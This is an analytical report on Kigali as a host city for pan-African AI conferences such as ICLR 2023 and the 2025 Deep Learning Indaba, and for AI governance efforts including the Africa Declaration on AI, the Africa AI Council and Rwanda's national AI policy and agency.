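# Kigali as a hub for pan-African AI meetings and governance

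## How Kigali came to host AI conferences

Kigali is the capital of Rwanda, a small landlocked country of about 14 million people in East Africa. Paul Kagame has been president since 2000, and his party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, has governed since the end of the 1994 genocide. In the last few years the city has become a regular meeting place for people who build artificial intelligence in Africa and people who make policy for it. In May 2023 it hosted the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main yearly machine learning research conferences. In April 2025 it hosted a governmental summit that produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering run by and for African machine learning researchers, met there that August.

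Some of the policy work is also done in Kigali. Smart Africa, an alliance of African states that promotes joint digital policy, has its headquarters there, and Kagame chairs its board. It is separate from the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 member states whose executive arm, the AU Commission, is based in Addis Ababa. C4IR Rwanda (Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution), a technology policy centre linked to the World Economic Forum, organised the April 2025 summit.

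### The conference trade

Rwanda had been building a conference business for years before AI conferences came to Kigali. The government treats meetings, incentives, conferences and exhibitions (MICE) as a branch of tourism with its own revenue targets. The Rwanda Convention Bureau, a subsidiary of the state's investment and tourism agency, the Rwanda Development Board, works to win these events. The Bureau's *Annual Report 2023* lists services that run from bid support and site inspections to meeting delegates at the airport. A large conference also needs several arms of the state, from security to immigration, and the Bureau has a central part in coordinating them, according to The New Times' *Rwanda sets sights on doubling MICE earnings to $224m by 2028*. Having a single contact inside the government is presumably a big help to research conferences that volunteers run in their spare time.

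Revenue has grown but remains well below plan. The New Times put it at $37 million for 2015. It had risen to $65 million by 2019 and was $85 million in 2024. For 2025, the Rwanda Development Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 165 events, 61,888 delegates and $94.7 million. That revenue was 11.8 per cent higher than in 2024 but slightly below the 2023 figure of $95.0 million, when there were about 65,800 delegates. It was also far below the $130 million the Board had projected for 2025. Reaching the 2028 target of $224 million now requires growth of about a third every year. For 2026, the Board reported 58 confirmed events worth an expected $15.7 million, against a projection of $156 million. Later bookings will have narrowed that gap.

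The main venue is the Kigali Convention Centre, which opened in 2016 together with a Radisson Blu hotel, five kilometres from the airport. Its management counts more than half a million conference delegates in the first ten years, according to an anniversary article, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Delegates fill about half of the hotel's occupied rooms, so the complex loses business when donors stop paying for meetings. The operator told The New Times (*Radisson Blu Kigali closes resilient 2025, eyes strong festive season, promising 2026*) that it had lost three major events in autumn 2025, that cuts at the American aid agency USAID had led to cancellations and smaller audiences, and that occupancy was around 60 per cent.

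Kigali placed second in Africa, behind Cape Town, in the 2024 ranking by the International Congress and Convention Association (ICCA), the meetings industry's association. ICCA will hold its congress in Kigali in October 2027, its first in Africa since 2004 (Thome, 2026, *Rwanda set to host the 66th ICCA Congress in 2027*).

A more recent measure of capacity is the Africa HealthTech Summit, which opened at the convention centre on 30 September 2026. The organisers forecast more than 5,900 delegates. Jean-Philbert Nsengimana, the summit's chairman, said in an interview that the first edition drew about 600 people to a small room (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). By his account, attendance had already doubled twice by 2025, to about 2,400. Yet that year's summit is missing from the Rwanda Development Board's list of the ten best-attended events of 2025, the smallest of which had 1,021 delegates.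 The Board and the organisers probably count different groups of people.

Kigali is easy to get into compared with other cities that host international conferences. The Board credits better air connections for part of a 23 per cent rise in air arrivals in 2025. According to Visit Rwanda's *Immigration & Visas*, citizens of every country can get a visa on arrival without applying first, and citizens of AU, Commonwealth and Francophonie states pay nothing for a 30-day stay. East Africans get six months. Some other nationalities, including Ghanaians, Senegalese and Singaporeans, get 90 days free. Americans pay $50, according to the International Trade Administration's *Rwanda Country Commercial Guide*.

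Rwanda's visa-free policy is older than the AI meetings. By 2018, visitors could generally get visas on arrival, and in March 2020 the immigration authority waived visas for citizens of more than 100 countries for limited stays. In November 2023, Kagame promised that any African could fly to Rwanda whenever they wished and pay nothing to enter. *Three things to know about Rwanda’s visa-free policy*, from the Embassy of Rwanda in Zimbabwe, traces this history. However, the International AIDS Society, which brought its HIV science conference to Kigali in 2025, warned delegates that airlines follow their own boarding policies and urged everyone to get a visa before travelling.

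### ICLR 2023

ICLR first looked to Africa because of visa problems. In 2018 Canada refused entry to a number of African researchers bound for NeurIPS, another major AI conference, in Montreal. That November VentureBeat reported that ICLR would move to Africa in 2020 because of visa issues. It was to be held in Addis Ababa, according to the Wikipedia entry *International Conference on Learning Representations*, but the pandemic moved that conference and the next two online.

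The ICLR organisers chose Kigali for 2023. Yan Liu, the general chair, and Been Kim, the senior programme chair, wrote in *Get Ready for ICLR 2023* that the return to a physical venue had taken many rounds of discussion. They did not explain why Kigali replaced Addis Ababa. Rwanda's entry rules alone would have been a good reason, since a researcher from Lagos or Nairobi could attend without first getting a visa from a consulate. Liu and Kim called it the first major AI conference in Africa, which is true if "major" means one of the big global conferences, though the Deep Learning Indaba had been meeting since 2017.

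ICLR ran from 1 to 5 May 2023 at the convention centre. Reviewers accepted 1,574 of 4,938 submissions, and the number of accepted papers rose 44 per cent from the year before, according to insideBIGDATA's *ICLR 2023 Paper Award Winners* (2023). In a later fact sheet, ICLR (2025) gives 3,758 participants from 73 countries. That figure must include people who watched online, because Liu and Kim had announced a limit of 2,000 in the venue. The fact sheet has no separate in-person count for Kigali and no African share. The African share would be the most useful figure, because the conference was held in Africa so that more Africans could attend.

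Liu and Kim wrote that the conference cost "drastically more". They attributed this to higher prices for everything from food and lodging to insurance and livestreaming, a venue limit that left fewer people on site to share the bill, a significant fall in sponsorship, and thin reserves after three online years. Only the venue limit has much to do with Kigali in particular, and sponsorship fell at a poor time for technology companies generally. In ISTRC's *ICLR 2023* (2023), a visiting doctoral student on a travel scholarship noticed the missing sponsors and regretted the small industry exhibition, but liked the size of the event, which made senior researchers easy to approach.

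Authors and attendees paid part of the cost, which worked against the purpose of coming to Africa. *ICLR 2023*, a personal account by someone who attended without institutional funding, describes skipping the three days of the main programme, mainly because of the prices but also because of work. A pass through IndabaX Rwanda covered the rest of the conference. This is a single case, but it shows how someone could live within reach of the conference, meet the visa requirements and still miss the keynotes.

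That pass came from a programme the organisers had built for local researchers. IndabaX events are national offshoots of the Deep Learning Indaba, and on 4 May IndabaX Rwanda shared a day at ICLR with Black in AI, a network of Black researchers. Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, ran a workshop the same day with Zindi, its African counterpart. The workshop included a live contest open only to attendees and aimed at those early in their careers.

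A third scheme, Tiny Papers, invited two-page submissions from people who might never have written a full conference paper. ICLR (2023) announced that the chairs had picked 14 of the 219 submissions for talks and 13 for posters. The main conference received more than twenty times as many submissions and had room to accept far more.

African researchers also had a place in the conference itself. Vukosi Marivate, who leads the Data Science for Social Impact (DSFSI) group at the University of Pretoria, was one of the programme chairs. His group listed talks by its students and two papers at the AfricaNLP workshop on African languages (DSFSI, 2023). One of the papers introduced the first news dataset for training software to recognise names in Tshivenda, a language of southern Africa. AfricaNLP was already in its fourth edition, as was the workshop on practical machine learning for developing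 countries, which had met at ICLR every year since 2020 (ICLR, 2023). Both communities had formed while the conference was online, and in Kigali they could meet in person.

### The Indaba in 2025

IndabaX Rwanda continued after the visitors left. It counted more than 250 people at its 2024 edition, held at Norrsken House, an entrepreneurs' centre in Kigali. The 2025 edition returned to the convention centre on 3 and 4 April, the same days as the governmental summit, and had 250 attendees, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *IndabaX* page. The parent event, the Deep Learning Indaba, came to Kigali four months later.

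The Deep Learning Indaba met from 17 to 22 August 2025 on the Kigali campus of the University of Rwanda, and some participants slept in dormitories. The year's theme was *urunana*, a word for holding hands. The Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2026) records 2,974 applications, 988 people attending in person and more than 200 online. The organisers gave 390 travel grants, up from 200 in Dakar the year before.

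Other details are less settled. The Rwanda Development Board reports 1,114 delegates for the same event. The Indaba's report gives the number of African countries represented as 47 in some places and 43 in another. Afonja, one of the three general chairs, also put it at 43 in *Building Africa’s AI Future Together* (2025). Women made up between 40 and 44 per cent of those attending, depending on the page, down from 50 per cent in Dakar.

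The programme leaned towards teaching. It included tutorials on the foundations of machine learning and on language models, 25 mentoring sessions, 277 research posters and 12 workshops chosen from 42 proposals. One hackathon, on measuring Africa's forests from space, drew 435 entries from 54 teams. Keynote speakers included Verena Rieser of Google DeepMind and Dina Machuve of DevData Analytics, and a panel discussed AI policy in Africa, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Press Release DLI 2025* (2025).

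The Indaba also published full proceedings for the first time. Reviewers accepted 19 of about 95 papers for publication in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, an established open archive. In one, Hussen and colleagues found that current language models support 42 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages.

Most of the funders the Indaba names are from outside Africa, including Canadian and British aid programmes, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome, Google DeepMind, Apple and Microsoft. Rwanda's ICT ministry and its Information Society Authority also contributed. The largest single donor covers less than 15 per cent of the annual budget, so losing any one funder would not close the event, though the trustees are still asking for commitments of more than a year. Funders also use the week to present their work. On 20 August, the Canadian High Commission and the Canadian and British governments'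 aid bodies held a roundtable alongside the Indaba on African projects they support, according to *Kigali roundtable spotlights responsible artificial intelligence for development partnerships* (2025) by IDRC, Canada's funder of research for development.

The organisers acknowledged several problems. Some keynotes were poorly attended because six days of parallel sessions spread people out. Food queues were long and drinking water was hard to find. The organisers thought the poster sessions, a recurring complaint, needed a fundamental redesign. These problems came as the event grew from some 600 or 700 people to about 1,000 in a year.

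### What stayed behind

ICLR has not returned to Africa. It met in Vienna in 2024 and Singapore in 2025, and Rio de Janeiro was the site for 2026. It is also now too large for the Kigali Convention Centre, unless it shrinks or splits into regional sites. Singapore had 10,435 people on site, five times the limit that Liu and Kim set for Kigali and well above even the forecast for the HealthTech Summit. The Indaba changes location by design, and met in South Africa, Kenya, Tunisia, Ghana and Senegal before coming to Kigali. IndabaX Rwanda stays in the country but is small, and the average grant to an IndabaX event in 2025 was $2,000.

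The clearest link between the two conferences is their shared organisers. Bruno Ssekiwere and Pierrette Mahoro Mastel, who helped organise the IndabaX day at ICLR 2023, were two of the three general chairs when the Indaba came to Kigali in 2025. Moayad Elamin, who also helped organise the IndabaX day, sat on the 2025 local committee. Two more of the 2023 organisers, Ulrich Paquet and Amal Rannen-Triki, also appear on the Indaba's executive board, so the Indaba's network seems at least as likely to have supplied ICLR's local programme as ICLR is to have strengthened the network. ICLR continued Tiny Papers after Kigali and had made it part of the workshops by 2025.

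It is impossible to tell from ICLR's own figures whether ICLR 2023 led to more African authors or attendees at later editions. The 2025 fact sheet lists the ten places that sent more than 200 participants, none of them in Africa, and gives no African total for any year. *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (Sallan, 2026) counts the countries behind only one year's papers, which is not enough to show a trend. Even a rise would be hard to attribute to Kigali, because AfricaNLP and the developing-countries workshop were already growing before the conference was held there.

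The Indaba has more short-term results to show, with 19 archived papers and 135 mentoring pairs in 2025, but its trustees concede that nobody had systematically measured its longer-term effects on careers and institutions. They are now starting to survey alumni at intervals of up to a year. The evidence of those effects so far is mostly testimony. Devon Jarvis, runner-up for the Indaba's doctoral award in 2026, started learning machine learning as a volunteer at the first Indaba in 2017. Nine years later, he had a doctorate from the University of the Witwatersrand and had set up a computational neuroscience laboratory in Africa.

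## The 2025 summit, the Africa Declaration and the Africa AI Council

ICLR and the Indaba were each held in Kigali for only a week, whereas Smart Africa's ties to the city go back to October 2013. That month, seven heads of state met there and adopted a manifesto that put information technology at the centre of their development plans. The AU's leaders endorsed it three months later.

### Smart Africa and the African Union

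Kagame chairs Smart Africa's board, which includes 42 African heads of state, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications), and representatives of companies and development partners, according to the Smart Africa press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025). The AU Commission and the ITU co-chair a steering committee below the board. Lacina Koné has run Smart Africa since 2019.

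Smart Africa usually asks one member state to lead on each subject, and South Africa led on AI. The resulting 2021 blueprint, "AI for Africa", advised governments on the opportunities and risks of AI and on drawing up national strategies.

The AU is a more formal body than Smart Africa, which is a voluntary alliance with companies on its board. AU member states can negotiate treaties, such as the AU convention on cybersecurity and personal data. Smart Africa can start projects and sign agreements with suppliers, but it cannot make rules for the continent.

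The AU also has its own continental AI strategy, which African ICT ministers unanimously endorsed in June 2024 (African Union, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2024) and the AU adopted that July. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) calls for sustained investment in electricity, broadband, computing power, data and skills.

Much of the AU's later work on AI has taken place in Addis Ababa. In May 2025, a few weeks after the Kigali summit, the AU Commission held a policy dialogue on AI regulation there with the Ethiopian government and a research institute, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025). Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is the AU's designated champion for AI. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty*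 reports that the AU's Peace and Security Council acknowledged his role when it discussed AI in April 2026. Work on continental AI policy is therefore split between Kigali and Addis Ababa, and the AU Commission takes part in both cities.

### The summit of April 2025

The Global AI Summit on Africa met at the Kigali Convention Centre on 3 and 4 April 2025. C4IR Rwanda and the Rwandan ICT ministry hosted it in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. In February, participants in the Paris AI summit had listed Kigali among the next "AI milestones", in a statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

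The main panel included Kagame, the chairperson of the AU Commission, the head of the ITU, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary and President Faure Gnassingbé of Togo. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) also lists remarks by Bill Gates and by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and sessions on data, health, farming and jobs. The Rwanda Development Board, which markets Kigali to conference organisers, also promoted the summit in the United States through an American consultancy, which distributed the programme page and filed it with the US Justice Department as foreign-agent material.

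C4IR Rwanda's own count was more than 2,000 attendees, and Chinasa Okolo, a researcher who attended, put the number at almost 2,000 in *AI is not Africa’s savior* (2025). The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* gives over 1,000, which may come from C4IR Rwanda's count of more than 1,000 international delegates. The summit was probably about twice the size of the Indaba that August.

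Smart Africa, C4IR Rwanda and the Kenyan technology company Qhala steered the drafting of the declaration, and the Gates Foundation supported the work. More than 50 countries contributed, according to the launch announcement, *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa* (Omilana, 2025).

### What the signatories promised

The declaration is only five pages long, including the French version, according to *A is for Africa*, a note by the law firm Deneys. Its preamble cites the AU Continental AI Strategy, Smart Africa's blueprint and the UN's Global Digital Compact, and much of its content comes from such documents. *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the summit, describes the declaration as combining components of these earlier frameworks.

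The declaration's commitments fall under seven headings, and some are worded much more strongly than others. The table is based on the full text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a copy of the version C4IR Rwanda published.

| Area | Commitments with "shall" | Softer or open wording |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Train AI practitioners through new curricula, stronger PhD programmes and public AI literacy | "Endorse" an African AI Scientific Panel |
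| Data | Create a framework for open African datasets and open models; develop data governance with common formats and encryption standards | None |
| Compute | Deploy sovereign computing for every region; secure affordable access for universities, research centres and start-ups; connect regional data centres | None |
| Market | Set up regional incubation hubs; adopt "Africa-first" procurement and use the continental free trade area to help products cross borders | None |
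| Investment | Direct the Africa AI Fund towards infrastructure, companies, training and research | The $60 billion fund "will be established", with no named founder |
| Governance | None beyond a promise to "support" | "Support" national AI policies in line with the AU strategy, and a platform for sharing knowledge |
| Institutional cooperation | None | "Endorse" the Africa AI Council |

The Declaration's firmest language covers some of its most expensive items. Signatories "shall" provide sovereign computing for the whole continent, but the text gives no capacity figure, list of sites or division of costs. They only "endorse" the creation of an advisory council, which costs very little by comparison. CIL (2025), the international law centre at the National University of Singapore, lists the computing, the fund and the Council together as "key commitments", so its summary does not show this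 difference in wording.

The declaration is not binding in the way a treaty is. It ends like one, with ministers and officials "duly authorized" to sign, but it has no deadlines and no clauses on ratification, entry into force, reporting or disputes. Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*, an entry in a policy tracker, classes it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement", but that label describes how many governments took part and creates no obligations.

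The fund has the same weakness. The declaration states only that the money will come from public, private and philanthropic sources. Split evenly among the signatory states, $60 billion would be about $1.15 billion each, which many of them could not pay. The drafters presumably expected most of the money to come from investors and donors, but they did not specify how much each source should contribute.

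### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories differ. Werner (2025), in *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund*, reported that all 55 AU members had endorsed the declaration, while Okolo gives 49. The list at the end of the declaration has 52 states, plus the AU and Smart Africa. This total of 54 matches the launch announcement, so 52 states is almost certainly correct. Okolo may have used an earlier list.

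The three AU members missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. Congo was in conflict with Rwanda at the time. The Sahrawi Republic claims Western Sahara, but Morocco, a signatory, controls most of it. Tanzania's absence is harder to explain. A boycott seems unlikely, because C4IR Rwanda listed Tanzania's education minister, Adolf Mkenda, among the summit's speakers.

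The list names the states that signed but not the people who signed for them. PC Tech Magazine's *Africa Declaration of Artificial Intelligence Launched to Drive Continental Governance and Innovation* reports that more than 20 African leaders, including ICT ministers, attended the launch, far fewer than the 52 signatories. It is unclear at what level the other governments signed. This matters because the declaration has no legal force, so its weight depends on whether someone senior in each government feels bound by it.

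### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa announced the Council before the summit, at a meeting in Rabat on 4 February 2025. It planned to present all 15 members in Kigali that April, according to TechAfrica News (2025). However, there were no members to present in April. Smart Africa's steering committee endorsed the idea at a meeting in Kigali, as CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* reported, and the declaration's signatories also endorsed it. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) described the endorsement as "in principle".

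Nominations closed on 12 September. Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the ITU ran the selection and received more than 400 applications from people of 57 nationalities. The AU has only 55 members, so some applicants must have come from outside the continent. Smart Africa announced the result that November at its Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, Guinea (Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025)).

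Seven members are ministers responsible for ICT, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. South Africa, which led the 2021 blueprint, has no minister on the Council, and neither does Ethiopia, whose prime minister is the AU's champion for AI.

Smart Africa calls the other eight members independent. They include regional executives from Google, Microsoft and Orange; the Gates Foundation's director for Africa; Karim Beguir, who founded the AI company InstaDeep; and Walid Naffati, who edits a Tunisian technology news site. The remaining two come from African AI research. Chenai Chair directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, and Vukosi Marivate co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba and was a programme chair of ICLR 2023.

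"Independent" here means independent of governments. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and AI services, and the Council advises on subjects such as computing infrastructure and markets. In these areas, the declaration calls for sovereign systems and "Africa-first" procurement. The Gates Foundation supported the drafting of the declaration, has a seat on the Council and gave Qhala start-up money to help Smart Africa write the Council's strategic plan, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. There is a reasonable case for including these people, since few others have built or paid for AI systems across many African countries. The Council can also only make recommendations, which limits the harm from a conflict of interest. Still, members who work for suppliers should probably not advise on procurement.

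The Council first met in person in March 2026, at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but gives no specific decision on any of them. The same week, Smart Africa signed an agreement with MeetKai, an American company, to pilot "sovereign" AI systems in five African countries. The Council is to oversee the pilot, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Smart Africa, MeetKai launch sovereign AI infrastructure pilot in five African countries* (2026). The systems run on MeetKai's own MKA1 product, so how sovereign they are will depend on who controls the data and the machines, and who has the right to change supplier.

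Most recently, on 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance, a non-profit that works on digital policy, announced an AI Leaders Collective in Kigali. It will bring outside experts and officials to the Council's six working groups, which cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. In each "sprint", participants will take one question from a working group and compare what has worked elsewhere. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) notes that the announcement included no dates for the first sprints and no explanation of how participants would be chosen.

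A year after the announcement in Conakry, the Council has members, working groups, a pilot to oversee and a new support network. It does not appear to have published a strategic plan or any of the recommendations the board created it to provide. Some of the delay was avoidable, since selecting the members took until seven months after the summit, though a year is not very long for a part-time body with seven ministers on it.

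In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (May 2025), Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo asked the Council to convene a temporary working group on AI safety. They expect the risks of advanced AI to fall disproportionately on Africa and want the continent to have its own experts. There has been no visible response. None of the six groups has safety as its main subject, though the governance group could take it up.

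### The fund, the scientific panel and a second summit

The $60 billion was a target from the start, and headlines about African leaders "pledging" it were wrong. Crystal Rugege, the head of C4IR Rwanda, described the fund to The New Times as an ambition to raise money. As of early December 2026, no government, company or foundation seems to have publicly pledged a specific sum to it, and the fund has no known manager or legal home.

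At the Nairobi AI Forum in 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a separate initiative to mobilise $10 billion for data, computing, skills and related needs. It is a sixth of the size of the Africa AI Fund, but it is backed by a development bank. Investors interested in African AI now have less reason to wait for the Kigali fund.

The African AI Scientific Panel seems to have got no further than the declaration. The signatories wanted experts from Africa and the diaspora to give policymakers evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and social effects. No members appear to have been named, and the declaration does not assign anyone to choose them. The Council had an organisation ready to run it, which is probably the main reason it exists and the panel does not.

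There is no public date for a second summit, though Okolo wrote in August 2025 that the organisers were preparing one. Other cities have held or planned continental AI events. Besides the Nairobi forum, a Pan African AI Summit was scheduled for September 2026 in Accra, with Koné as a featured speaker, according to allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit* (2026). Smart Africa has its secretariat in Kigali but made its largest announcements about the Council in Rabat, Conakry and Barcelona.

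### The East African declaration of 2026

Kigali hosted another intergovernmental AI meeting in 2026, on a regional scale. The East African Community (EAC) is a bloc of eight states whose science and technology commission is based in Kigali. The commission and the bloc's inter-university council planned a conference on AI at the convention centre for 4 to 6 March (East African Community, *EASTECO and IUCEA to Host 4th Regional Science, Technology and Innovation Conference*, 2026), but it took place from 30 March to 1 April (Agaba, *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty*).

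More than 450 delegates from all eight East African Community member states came to Kigali for talks on AI at the regional conference, according to EAC Germany's *The East African Community takes a defining step*. Congo and Tanzania, two of the three countries missing from the Africa Declaration, took part, though sending delegates is a smaller step than signing.

On the last day, ministers adopted a declaration that resembles the continental one. *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development* (Benamara, 2026) lists a regional AI fund, a centre of excellence, shared data centres and computing, common curricula and qualifications, and support for African language models. The fund would mix public and private money, but Benamara gives no amount. Ministers also backed an alliance of universities and research bodies that had launched in Kigali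 two days earlier.

The EAC has since taken small follow-up steps. Its experts validated a regional AI strategy for 2026 to 2031, according to ITWeb Africa's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy*, although a draft was still before ministers in mid-November (Whitehead (2026), in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). Ministers have also approved an introductory AI module for university students in every field and directed member states to consider adding it to degree programmes, as The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026) reported. An instruction to "consider" is weak, but a finished module is more concrete than anything the continental declaration's promises on curricula seem to have produced so far, and it came within about seven months. The EAC had an inter-university council that could do the work, and its ministers meet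 regularly and can check on progress.

The AU has mostly played a supporting role in these Kigali meetings. Benamara names the AU Commission and AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, among the partners behind the EAC declaration, and an AU science policy officer spoke at the conference (allAfrica's *Regional Collaboration Critical for Africa's AI Future*). AUDA-NEPAD also brought experts to Kigali in early 2023 to work on a draft continental AI strategy, more than a year before ministers endorsed the final one.

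## What Kigali's universities, policy bodies and computing projects supply

In the Africa Declaration, governments promised to train more AI practitioners and build computing capacity on the continent. Kigali's universities had already been training practitioners for years, but the work on computing capacity is much further behind.

### Carnegie Mellon University Africa

Carnegie Mellon University, an American university known for computer science and engineering, set up its Kigali branch, CMU-Africa, with the Rwandan government in 2011. It offers master's degrees in information technology, electrical and computer engineering, and engineering artificial intelligence. The AI degree takes 16 to 20 months and covers uses of AI in fields such as energy, transport, farming and health, according to Mastersportal's *Engineering Artificial Intelligence*. Carnegie Mellon says standards and requirements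 are the same as in Pittsburgh.

Carnegie Mellon University Africa is small. It had 130 students in 2019, when it was about to move into a building with room for about 300, according to JBHE's *Carnegie Mellon University-Africa Set to Open a New Campus in Kigali, Rwanda* (2019). JBHE's *Conrad Tucker Has Been Named Director of Carnegie Mellon University in Africa* (2023) reported more than 300 students and over 550 alumni by December 2023, so the building filled in about four years. The university limits admissions to protect the quality of teaching, its dean of engineering told TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet. In autumn 2022 the students came from 21 African countries. The class that graduated in May 2025 came from 15, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-Africa Graduates Charged To Lead with Purpose, Integrity and Innovation* (2025).

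Rwanda covered much of CMU-Africa's early cost. Under the original agreement, it provided the campus and was to pay the university nearly $100 million over ten years, TribLive reported. In 2022 the Mastercard Foundation committed $275.7 million, of which $175 million is an endowment for the school and the rest pays for a centre on digital inclusion. At a typical payout of 4 to 5 per cent, the endowment would yield $7 million to $9 million a year, slightly less than Rwanda's original annual commitment. CMU-Africa's funding is therefore much more secure than the Indaba's.

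Some of the foundation's support reaches other universities through Afretec, a network of African engineering and technology universities that CMU-Africa leads. A $250,000 Afretec grant supports Wakanda AI, a 2024–2027 project on speech technology for African languages. Afretec also awards seed grants of up to $50,000. The 2025 awards listed by Wits University include a University of Rwanda project on AI skills gaps in the construction industry, with partners at CMU-Africa and the University of Lagos. CMU-Africa also co-directs the Upanzi Network, which gives one-year seed grants to partner laboratories working on digital public infrastructure (Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-Africa expands digital public infrastructure initiative*). Grants of this size can pay for a few researchers and datasets, but not for training large models.

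According to the university's 2022 figure, close to 90 per cent of graduates have a job within a year. Some work in start-ups, at the World Bank or in government, including Rwanda's, and others have gone on to doctorates in the United States and Europe. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-Africa Celebrates New Location*, the director at the time said that over 90 per cent had started businesses or were working in their home countries. The university has an interest in reporting high numbers, and neither figure measures how many graduates stay in Kigali. Probably only a minority do, since the students come from so many countries.

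This helps the continent more than it helps Rwanda. In a June 2026 opinion piece on allAfrica, Carl Mabuka described looking for one person in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. Mabuka's list had two people on it, both booked for the year. That is one employer's experience, but UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026) also names the limited pool of advanced AI talent as a key constraint.

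### AIMS Rwanda and the University of Rwanda

The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of graduate schools, has a campus in Kigali. The African Master's in Machine Intelligence began there in 2018 with money from Google and Facebook. Later classes studied at AIMS campuses in Ghana and Senegal, so not all of the programme's graduates trained in Kigali.

AIMS Rwanda's recent graduates are mainly mathematicians. In June 2026, 43 students of 11 African nationalities, 20 of them women, received its regular master's degree in mathematical sciences (AIMS Rwanda, 2026). Another 30 students, from 12 countries, completed a programme in mathematical epidemiology and malaria modelling (Rwanda's Ministry of Education, *Minister Nsengimana Reaffirms Rwanda's Commitment to Science and Innovation*). Some will presumably go into AI, which uses much of the same mathematics.

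The University of Rwanda has added AI and machine learning to its courses. Its data science centre has a high-performance computer, and its centre for connected devices hosts an AI laboratory set up with money from Canada's IDRC. Hanyurwimfura (2026), the acting director of the connected-devices centre, describes both in *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence*.

KT Press' *University of Rwanda Launches AI Degree Program* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Cabinet approved a Rwanda Institute of Computing within the university, with advanced degrees in AI and cybersecurity and a planned start that September. The institute will give students from the Rwanda Coding Academy, a state school for young programmers, a route into specialised degrees. Of these programmes, it seems the most likely to ease the local shortage, but it will take some years to produce graduates.

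### The National AI Policy

Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National AI Policy on 20 April 2023. The utilities regulator, RURA, and the Ministry of ICT and Innovation developed it with support from C4IR Rwanda, a German development programme and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The ministry's public summary, *The National AI Policy*, makes 14 recommendations in six areas: skills, computing, data, the public sector, private companies and ethics. It also lists about 75 activities over five financial years, starting in 2023/24, and names institutions to lead them.

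Many of these activities are studies, workshops and guidelines. The more substantial ones include tax relief and grants for employers who retrain staff, a special visa for exceptional talent, AI modules in schools, a fund to invest in start-ups alongside private investors, and prototypes for five national AI projects. The full policy has a budget for this work, but the summary leaves it out.

*Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (Nkurunziza, 2026) quotes Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, as saying that 70 per cent of the policy is about skills. Moses Mugisha, in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), repeats the figure as a share of the policy's substantive content. The summary does not support it. Skills are one of six areas and account for four of the 14 recommendations and 21 of the activities, or a little over a quarter. Some activities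 in other areas also involve training, but not enough to reach 70 per cent. Perhaps the figure refers to the budget.

The policy was early but not Africa's first. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* dates Mauritius's strategy to 2018, Egypt's to 2020, and both Rwanda's and Tunisia's to 2022. The 2022 date for Rwanda probably comes from the policy document itself, since the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's copy of *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* is dated April 2022. If the policy were dated by its Cabinet approval instead, it would come after Tunisia's and in the same year as those of Ghana, Benin and Senegal.

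### The National AI Agency and C4IR Rwanda

To carry out the policy, the government planned to open a Responsible AI Office inside the ICT ministry within a year to coordinate the other institutions and monitor progress. The ministry established a national AI office, according to CoinGeek's *Rwanda pushes for safe and responsible AI development*. But three years later Ingabire told The New Times that AI work was spread across several institutions, none of which had a single mandate to lead it nationally.

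On 8 June 2026 the Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to take on that role. Ingabire named five problems it should fix: slow implementation, difficulty attracting talent, and too little usable data, computing and investment. The agency will also monitor and evaluate projects under the national policy, according to Capmad's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy*. The 2023 plan gave much of this work to the Responsible AI Office, so the agency looks like a second attempt at the same job, with a broader remit and presumably more authority.

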